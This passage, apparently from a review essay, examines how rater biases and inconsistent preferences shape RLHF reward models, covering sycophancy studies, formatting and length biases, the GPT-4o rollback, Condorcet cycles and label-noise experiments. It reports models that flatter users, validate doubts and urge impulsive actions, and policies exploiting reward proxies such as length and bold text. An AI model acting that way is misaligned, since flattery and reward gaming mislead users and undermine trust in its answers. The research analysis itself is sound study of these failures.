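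They also prove that a reward that fits the data poorly will still favour agreement if the data's bias toward agreement is large enough. Suppose all recorded and predicted win rates on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average. The reward is then guaranteed to favour agreement if the average log-odds are above 0.56, which corresponds to a uniform win rate of 64%.

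In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence that raters favour agreement. They analysed preference data Anthropic had published and, according to Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites their further finding that optimizing against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

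Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the tilt. Raters may like a supportive tone even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the misconception and mark the correction as wrong. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They offer this as a conjecture and don't test it. They also note that the tilt favors the user's view, whichever side of a debate that is, so a dataset that covers both sides equally can still teach a reward model to favor agreement.

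### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. Some prompts included a tentative guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

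On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrective ones. This share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrective responses scored higher on the other prompts, so these models don't reward agreement more in general.

The team then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that the model was more sycophantic after further training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

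The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses, which makes the best-of-N result less surprising. The result shows that the gap carries over from one set of responses to another, including responses from a different model. The experiment doesn't measure the raters' own bias, so the claim that this bias passes from raters to the reward rests on the theory and on Sharma and colleagues' data. The gap may also partly reflect style, because the two instructions probably produced different tones as well as different positions, and the team didn't control for length or sentiment.

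### Formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) introduced a bias themselves and tracked it through the whole process. They first examined about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, where people judge rival models' answers. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred responses and 4.5% of rejected ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%. These differences alone don't prove a bias, since better answers may use more formatting. The team therefore made pairs of responses that were identical except for the formatting. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

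The main experiment used a preference dataset with every formatted response removed and a small number of pairs added in which the formatted version of a response always won. The table shows how often the resulting reward models scored the formatted version higher in 200 test pairs.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
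| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs at most. But the team had removed all other examples of the formatting, so the added pairs, which all favoured it, were almost the only evidence the reward model had about it. The experiment shows that a few consistent labels can set the reward for a rare feature, but not that 1% of biased labels would outweigh many opposing ones.

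Optimization then amplified the planted bias. With a reward model trained on 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, increasing N from 1 to 256 raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The team also used this reward model to train a language model that rarely used bold text.

| Training method | Uses bold | Uses lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
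|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Offline DPO trained on responses from the starting model, few of which contained bold text to reward. Iterative DPO drew new responses from the updated model in each of three rounds, so bold text became more common in its training data. Each round also used the latest model as the reference for the KL penalty. In the ideal case, three such rounds multiply the starting probabilities by exp(3r̂/β), equivalent to a single round with β cut to a third.

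The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The win rate tripled under iterative DPO, but GPT-4 favors bold text, so we can't tell how much of that was real improvement. The planted bias changed the model's style drastically but didn't ruin its ability. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which doesn't depend on a judge's taste, went from 76.9% to 80.5% under iterative DPO and to 73.6% under PPO.

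### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had studied the same pattern earlier with response length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. To separate the effect of length from other factors, they sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and measured how much the reward rose within each bin.

| Dataset | Label favours longer response | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
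|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

WebGPT's labels come from human raters, Stack's from upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD's from an automatic procedure. WebGPT's labels have the weakest bias towards longer answers, yet length accounts for nearly all of the policy's reward gain on that dataset. So the strength of the bias in the labels doesn't by itself determine how much the policy exploits it.

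Singhal and colleagues traced the difference to what the reward models learned easily. On most training pairs, the learned gap between the two responses stayed near zero. Where the gap was large, it mostly favoured the longer response, including on many pairs where the rater had chosen the shorter one. The limit r* + b describes a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. A real one may learn an obvious feature well and quality poorly, and then the bias makes up a larger part of the learned reward than of the raters' judgements.

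In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models from different random seeds, trained each as a reward model on the same preferences, and combined their scores. The ensemble did better than a single reward model. In one summarization test with best-of-N, the outputs it chose beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the average individual reward model.

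But the ensemble didn't remove errors that all five models shared. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, yet reinforcement learning against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. Averaging cancels the mistakes that reward models make independently, just as more labels cancel random label flips, but it doesn't remove a bias they share.

One of their results is evidence against the view that raters are the source of the problem. In a dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of the training responses and were equally common among preferred and rejected ones. Since the labels didn't favour lists overall, the reward models must have learned to favour them from other features that occur with lists, or from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' reward model likewise slightly favoured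 bold text after they had removed every bold example. A learned reward can therefore contain a systematic bias even when the labels have no matching overall bias.

Later work tried to stop the reward from depending on length. Zhang and colleagues list approaches including loss functions with a length term, penalties on long responses, and reward models that score length and quality separately. AlpacaEval's developers added the length adjustment, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes less compute-intensive ensembles in which the models share most of their parameters, and notes that approaches based on a single reward model can still inherit systematic biases.

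### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

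Shapira and colleagues' theory shows how a modest change in weighting could do this. When a developer combines several reward signals, the overall mean reward gap is the weighted sum of the gaps in each signal. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement on average, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 higher than correction. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined reward favours correction by 0.2. With weights of 60% and 40%, it favours agreement by 0.1, and optimization starts to push the model towards agreement.

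OpenAI reports that its offline evaluations before release generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test aimed at sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. The user trial couldn't detect sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, which sycophantic answers tend to win.

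The episode fits the amplification account, and also the conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts give the most biased labels. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because several things changed at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

### When a bias does little harm

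A biased reward can still improve the policy. The covariance formula holds for any bounded quantity, so g can be the true reward itself. Under weak pressure,

change in true reward ≈ Cov₀(r*, r̂) / β = [Var₀(r*) + Cov₀(r*, b)] / β

If the bias is unrelated to quality, the second term, the covariance, is zero and the true reward rises as it would without the bias. If raters give extra credit to long answers, and long answers tend to be better, the true reward rises faster. It falls from the start only if the bias favours bad responses so strongly that the negative covariance is larger in magnitude than the variance.

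Comparing rewards at the same β makes the biased one look better than it is, because a reward with larger gaps also moves the policy further from its starting point. For a fixed KL divergence, the gain under weak optimization pressure is proportional to the correlation between r* and r̂, and no reward correlates more strongly with r* than r* itself. But real reward models capture quality imperfectly, and a crude proxy such as length may do nearly as well as they do.

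Singhal and colleagues found this. They replaced the learned reward with a score that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. The table shows how often language models, acting as judges, preferred each trained model to its starting model.

| Dataset | Learned reward | Length only | Length only, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 58% |
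| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 51% |

The judges may also have favoured longer answers, but that can't explain the whole improvement. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than length-only training with the penalty (141 tokens against 118), but those answers won only 48% of the time.

Removing the KL penalty eliminated most of the advantage on RLCD and about half of it on WebGPT. As optimization pressure increases, its effect on true reward depends on the covariance between true and learned reward among the responses the policy now produces, not among its original ones. For example, longer answers may be better on average when most answers are short, but once the policy writes only long answers, extra length may add only padding.

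A gain in average reward can also hide a loss on particular prompts. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may improve most of a chatbot's answers because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it can make answers worse when the user is mistaken and would rather not hear it.

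## The case that cyclic and context-dependent preferences have no reward to recover

Biased raters behave as if they followed a single wrong reward, r* + b, but raters whose preferences form a cycle follow no single reward at all. In the earlier example of three equal groups who rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, every pair splits two to one, but the fitted rewards are equal and give each pair a predicted split of 50%. The reward model's average loss is 0.693 per comparison however many labels it trains on, while a model that predicted the recorded 67% would get 0.637.

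Each group has a perfectly good reward of its own. The trouble starts when a developer wants one reward for all three.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that a single person who weighs several criteria may also have cyclic preferences. Suppose a rater picks whichever response is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and tone. If the order is A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on clarity and C > A > B on tone, the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

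### Scores plus a cyclic remainder

Most sets of preferences are partly consistent and partly cyclic. Jiang and colleagues' method, HodgeRank, separates the two parts. Let X(A, B) be the log-odds that raters prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, X(A, B) = r(A) − r(B), so the log-odds around any loop cancel out:

X(A, B) + X(B, C) + X(C, A) = 0

Jiang and colleagues call the left-hand side the curl of the triangle. For the three groups above it is 3 ln 2, or 2.08. HodgeRank fits score differences to the recorded log-odds by least squares, and the cyclic remainder is the difference between the log-odds and that fit. With three responses and the same number of comparisons for each pair, the remainder on every pair is a third of the curl.

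A remainder can exist without any cycle. In the earlier example of random flips, A was truly 1 better than B, B was 2 better than C, and raters flipped 20% of labels. HodgeRank splits the resulting log-odds as follows.

| Pair | Recorded log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.569 | 0.456 | 0.113 |
| B over C | 0.987 | 0.874 | 0.113 |
| C over A | −1.217 | −1.330 | 0.113 |

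Most raters still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the majority preferences are transitive. With the same scores, the remainder would have to exceed 1.330 before most raters preferred C to A, creating a cycle. Summed over the pairs, the squared log-odds equal the squared score differences plus the squared remainders, so the remainder's share of the total measures how poorly a single set of scores fits the data. That share is about 1.4% here and 100% for the three groups.

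The measure is harder to interpret with one label per pair. If each label counts as +1 or −1, the curl of a triangle has magnitude 1 or 3. Only a magnitude of 3 indicates a cycle. A consistent rater still produces a magnitude of 1 on every triangle, because A's win over C counts the same as its win over B. And if raters skip some pairs, every triangle can be consistent even when a longer loop, say of six responses, is not.

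Jiang and colleagues also distinguish local from global inconsistency. In their example, diners might have no stable order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A reward could likewise separate good responses from bad ones reliably but rank the best ones arbitrarily. Such a reward could filter out bad responses, but the arbitrary ranking would be a problem for best-of-N, which has to choose among the best.

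### When a reward can get every majority right

A remainder rules out an exact Bradley–Terry fit, but some reward might still rank every pair as the majority does. Such a reward must satisfy r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′, but the gap can be any size. Assuming no exact ties, Liu and colleagues prove that one exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next.

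No reward can fit a cycle, as explained earlier. If there is no cycle, we can construct a reward that fits the preferences. Some response must beat all the others, because otherwise we could start anywhere, keep moving to a response that beats the current one, and eventually return to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We then give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest, using lower scores each time.

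Checking triples is enough to detect a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle to three responses.

How likely is a cycle? With three responses there are six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of the six produce one. Their main theorem concerns what happens as responses multiply. It assumes a fixed panel of at least three raters, each of whom independently ranks all n responses according to the Luce model. In this model every response has a positive weight, and a rater fills in a ranking from the top down, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight among those left. If all the weights lie within a fixed range, then

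probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the size of the panel and the range of weights.

We can see why by dividing the responses into separate triples. When the weights are equal, three raters produce a cycle on a given triple only if their rankings are the three rotations of one order. This happens in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Separate triples are independent, so with 300 responses the chance that none of the 100 triples is cyclic is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or 0.3%.

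Condorcet winners also become rare, though more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance that one exists shrinks like n^(−1/2) with three raters and n^(−2/3) with five. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) established these rates for equal weights, an assumption voting theorists call impartial culture. Liu and colleagues extended them to unequal weights. Even a response with a much larger weight than the rest becomes unlikely to be a Condorcet winner as n grows, provided the ratio of weights stays bounded.

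### Do real raters fit the ranking model?

The theorem is weaker evidence against rewards than it looks, because the Luce model is consistent with a reward. In that model, a randomly drawn rater ranks y above y′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′), where λ and λ′ are the weights of the two responses. Setting r = ln λ turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The population's preferences therefore fit a reward exactly and contain no cycles, and a reward model trained on enough labels from new raters would recover that reward. The cycles appear because the theorem keeps the panel small while the number of responses grows. With enough triples of responses, the combined preferences of a few raters are bound to form a cycle in at least one triple.

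Such a cycle is real if the model is meant to please exactly these three people. If they stand in for a larger public, it is sampling error, and more raters would remove it. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman made this distinction for elections in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, where they asked how often a voting procedure applied to a sample matches the majority preferences of the population.

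Differences in quality also make cycles much rarer. Under the Luce model, if three responses are 1 apart in reward, three raters produce a cycle among them 1.1% of the time instead of 5.6%. If the responses are 2 apart, this falls to 0.03%. With 101 raters and gaps of 1, the probability of a cycle is below one in a million.

Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, studied the opposite limit, in which the number of responses is fixed and the number of raters grows. An adversary chooses every rater's underlying preferences, and independent noise then perturbs them. Under mild conditions, the worst-case chance of a cycle either shrinks exponentially as raters are added or doesn't approach zero. It shrinks for Luce raters with unequal weights, but not for the three groups at the start of this section, because a larger sample only reproduces their cycle more faithfully.

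Impartial culture lies on the boundary, because every pair in the population is tied. The chance of a cycle among three responses rises from 5.6% with three raters to 8.8% with very many. List (2001), in *Epistemic democracy*, showed for three options that even slight systematic deviations from impartial culture make the chance of a cycle approach zero, or less typically one, as voters are added. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, by Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, treats impartial culture as a worst case. That can only hold among populations that have no cycle themselves, since the three groups are certain to produce one.

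Majority preferences are less likely to cycle when people's tastes share a structure. Suppose raters differ only in how long they like an answer to be, and each prefers whichever response is closer to their ideal length. These preferences are single-peaked, and majorities based on them can't cycle. If A, B and C are short, medium and long answers, the ranking C > A > B isn't single-peaked because it puts the medium answer last. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, report an earlier simulation in which the group's ordering was more likely to be transitive when more voters were single-peaked. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls the impartial culture assumption highly unrealistic and cites a survey of 37 empirical studies that found cycles possible but probably not widespread.

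Liu and colleagues' other assumptions are also strong. They assume that raters strictly rank every response, but acknowledge that in practice raters rank only a few. They also assume that the weights stay within a fixed range as n grows, so the responses become closer in quality. This is plausible for a language model, which can paraphrase one answer endlessly, but it means that many of the cycles involve responses that are nearly as good as one another. The theorem about when a reward exists does not depend on these assumptions. It holds for any majorities without ties, so the open question is how often cycles occur in real populations, as opposed to small panels.

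### Hidden context

A reward can also fail to represent people's preferences when those preferences contain no cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the labelling instructions, the day of the week and the rater's momentary lapses.

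They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But if all users pick the answer they prefer, 80% of labels favour leaving the grant out, and the reward model scores the answer without it higher by ln 4, or about 1.39.

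Now suppose that the low-income students gain only 1 unit. Mentioning the grant then loses 0.6 units on average, but the labels are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data. A sensible target for the reward does exist here, but the labels don't contain enough information to find it.

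If raters choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the strength of their preferences affects how often an answer wins. The grant answer would win 41.5% of comparisons when the minority gains 20 units and 36% when it gains 1. But a gain of 20 has almost the same effect as a gain of 5, because a rater can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order still matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, and that distribution is not too unusual. This result resembles the averaging argument for random error. It does not apply to the grant because the disagreement is concentrated on one answer and is much stronger on one side.

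They tested the effect on Anthropic's public preference data, in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, and the combined data did not indicate which criterion applied to which pair. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving, to check how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

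| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Almost any way of merging the two sets of labels would give an intermediate result, so the experiment doesn't confirm any particular theory of how they merge. It does show that raters who follow their instructions consistently can still produce a reward that scores a harmful answer above the alternative a quarter of the time.

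Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by predicting a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one. On the combined data, the model's average scores accounted for 53% of the variation in utility, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves, a sign that something is missing from the inputs. Ranking responses by the bottom percentile of their range cut the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking this way means favouring the harsher judgement when criteria conflict. That is useful against jailbreaks, but it could also suppress an answer that a minority badly needs and others dislike.

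### A Condorcet winner in second place

When a single reward can't represent everyone, training still produces a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores under hidden context too.

The proof takes one step. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives, for every response y,

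Σ σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = Σ P(y preferred to y′)

with both sums over the rivals y′. The fit therefore gives each response the same average win rate as the raters did. Since a higher score raises a response's predicted chance against any rival, the order of the scores must be the order of the average win rates.

This order can differ from what majorities prefer. Suppose three raters rank the responses A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A, an example that Liu and colleagues use with different labels. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. A response's Borda score is the number of times a rater places a rival below it. A scores 3 × 2 = 6, B scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C scores 2. The fitted rewards follow the Borda scores, so they rank B above A.

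| Pair | Share of raters | Predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B's reward is 0.30 higher than A's. Best-of-N therefore returns B whenever it draws both, and a KL-penalized policy that was initially equally likely to produce either produces B about 21 times as often as A at β = 0.1. This example has no cycle, so by Liu and colleagues' theorem there is a reward that agrees with every majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit does not recover it.

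B comes first because every rater prefers it to C, although no rater considers C the best response. If raters compared only A and B, A would lead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

This isn't obviously a mistake. Every rater puts B first or second, while two of the five put A last. If the steps between ranks are equally large for everyone, B gives the higher average satisfaction. People who favor majority rule will want A, while those who favor broad acceptability will want B. The objection is that the loss function determines which criterion is applied without anyone having chosen between them.

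Borda scoring also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three raters who favour A falsely report A > C > B, the points become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, so A wins. A developer who looked only at the labels would see a 3-to-2 majority for C over B, even though no rater actually prefers C to B.

Comparing some pairs more often than others, which broke the tie in the earlier 70% cycle, can also change the winner here. If raters compare A with B twice as often as they compare either with C, A and B receive equal rewards. At three times as often, A leads by 0.12, even though the raters' opinions have not changed. When the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the mix of pairs affects only how precisely the scores are estimated, but here it determines which response the policy learns to produce. Developers might well collect more comparisons between strong candidates,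 or train on whatever pairs the current policy generates, and so pick the winner by accident.

### The reply from one label per pair

These results raise the question of why RLHF works as well as it does. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), the five researchers who proved the impossibility theorem, offer an answer in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They observe that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They assume that exactly one rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt, though different pairs may have different raters and the labels may form cycles. Under this assumption, they prove that the reward model ranks a response first if it wins all its comparisons, and that if the labels form a complete ranking, the model reproduces it.

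The reason is that every recorded win rate is now 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is just its number of wins divided by the number of its rivals. A response that beats everything has the most wins. (Strictly, no finite scores fit a response that never loses, because raising its score always improves the fit. A small penalty on large scores, which Siththaranjan and colleagues include, fixes this without changing the order.)

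The theorem assumes that every pair is labeled and that each has the same number of labels. Xiao and colleagues note that an earlier counterexample to majority consistency relies on unequal numbers of comparisons. The assumption is closest to the truth when raters rank all the responses in a small set. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, a rater ranked four to nine responses to each prompt.

A more serious limitation is that the "Condorcet winner" in this theorem is the winner according to the labels, which may not be the response that a majority of raters prefers to every other. Suppose that for each pair, we draw one of the five raters at random to label it. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, because it always beats C and beats A with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three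 rewards are equal. A therefore comes first less often than B, even though a majority prefers A to both other responses.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately, while a reward model learns from many prompts at once. Suppose the data contain a thousand versions of roughly the same question, each with responses like A, B and C and one random rater per pair. A network that gives each type of response the same score in all thousand cases is in effect fitting recorded win rates of 60%, 60% and 100%, so it ranks B first again. Only a network that memorized each prompt's labels would match the theorem, and it would be learning the opinions of whichever raters judged that prompt.

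For developers who can get several raters per pair, Xiao and colleagues also propose replacing the labels on each pair with a single majority label before fitting, so that the reward ranks responses by how many other responses they beat. For the five raters, A then has two wins, B one and C none. A Condorcet winner always ranks first if one exists, but in a three-way cycle every response has one win, so the rewards are still equal. Methods that do not give each response a single score, such as Nash learning from human feedback, handle that case differently.

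### Richer reward models and cycles

All these results treat responses as separate items, each free to have any score. A real reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and computes the score from that, so responses with the same embedding must get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how cycles change as the embedding becomes more detailed.

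Let p be the share of raters who prefer one response to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from this one. Dong and colleagues show that the reward model's loss, beyond the unavoidable minimum, splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(learned gap))

The first part, the embedding loss, measures the information lost when the embedding treats different responses as the same. The second part, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single set of scores.

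The three groups from the start of this section show this trade-off. Suppose the embedding doesn't distinguish A from C. A beats B 67% of the time and C beats B 33% of the time, which averages to 50%. Equal scores fit that average exactly, so the agreement cost is zero, while the embedding loss is 0.057 per pair. A richer embedding that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss, but it exposes the cycle, which raises the agreement cost to 0.057.

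Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the cycle sum, which Jiang and colleagues call the curl. They tested the split on synthetic preferences and on real data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. With more embedding dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They conclude that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

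In the three-group example the total is the same for both embeddings, and in general the best achievable total can't rise when an embedding gains detail, because a model using the more detailed embedding could always assign the same scores as one using the coarser embedding. If the total does rise, the cause must be something other than the added detail, such as imperfect fitting or a restriction on which rewards are allowed. Dong and colleagues' lower bound imposes such a restriction by requiring every predicted win rate to be no further from 50% than the rate it is meant to match. They describe this as mild, but the ordinary fit to the five raters violates it by predicting that A beats C 78% of the time when the raters' figure is 60%.

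The decomposition doesn't depend on that limit, and it shows when a larger reward model stops helping. More capacity can eliminate the embedding loss, but once a model distinguishes all the responses, the agreement cost depends only on the raters' disagreements.

Dong and colleagues also consider repeated rounds in which the developer refits the embedding and the reward, then shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses. They show that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next, and that the process can settle only when the reward is constant over everything the policy produces. The second result depends on each round starting from the previous policy. If the KL penalty is always measured against the original policy, training can settle while the reward still distinguishes between responses.

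## Whether random label errors stay harmless once a reward model is fitted

According to the averaging argument, random flips shrink the gaps between learned rewards but mostly keep responses in the right order, given enough labels and a flexible enough model. When researchers test this by flipping labels on purpose, reward models usually still pick the right response in most test pairs. However, accuracy on test pairs may not reveal changes in what the rewards depend on.

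### Accuracy with flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until 30–40% of labels were wrong. As the formula for random flips implies, predicted win rates moved towards 50% instead of reversing.

With 30% of labels flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept between 88% and 96% of their best accuracy. The worst combination, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's public preference dataset, HH-RLHF, kept 79%. That figure understates the loss because guessing gets half the pairs right. If the model's best accuracy was 70%, it fell to about 55% and lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

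*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also supports the view that random errors average out. In its experiment, 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, yet the results still followed the scaling trend its theory predicts, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend emerges clearly. But the labels were generated from the Bradley–Terry model, so the errors fell mostly on close pairs and matched the noise that the loss function assumes.

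Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some labels with a random level and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a loss that uses the grades. A random level has a three in seven chance of favouring the other response, so replacing 25% of labels reverses only about 11% of the stated preferences. The table gives accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks.

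| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at 25% as matching the clean baseline, which is true of RM-Bench, but RewardBench accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points. Variation between training runs may explain part of this fall. When they instead moved labels up or down by one level, which never reverses a stated preference, RewardBench accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% with no clear trend.

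### Wu's swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) combined a study of human raters with a label-flipping experiment. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 participants missed all four. In 21% of cases, the explanation drew on the swapped response. One participant praised a response as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet.

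In another 34.5% of cases, the explanation matched the response the participant had actually chosen, so many people who didn't report a swap still remembered something of their choice.

The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because the swap came after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary labelling platform would have recorded the original choice. But the result does suggest that raters seldom catch recording mistakes. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

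Language models are not an obvious replacement for human raters. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but some relied on the reasons they had written earlier in the conversation to reject it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 1.5% of the time when it had given reasons for its choice, and 51.7% of the time when it had given only the choice.

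### Wu's flipped labels

For the flipping experiment, Wu used the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The main measure was the reward margin, the average learned reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one in held-out pairs. The margin halved at a flip rate of about 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

Some of this shrinkage is expected from averaging. Under the formula for random flips, a 25% flip rate halves small gaps, and a 15% rate halves a true gap of 3. Gemma's margin shrank less than this, and Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption.

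The changes in order are a bigger problem for the averaging argument. The table shows how much DeBERTa's accuracy fell and the share of test pairs it ordered differently from the clean model. The last two columns follow from the first two results.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Pairs reordered | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 6% | 5% |
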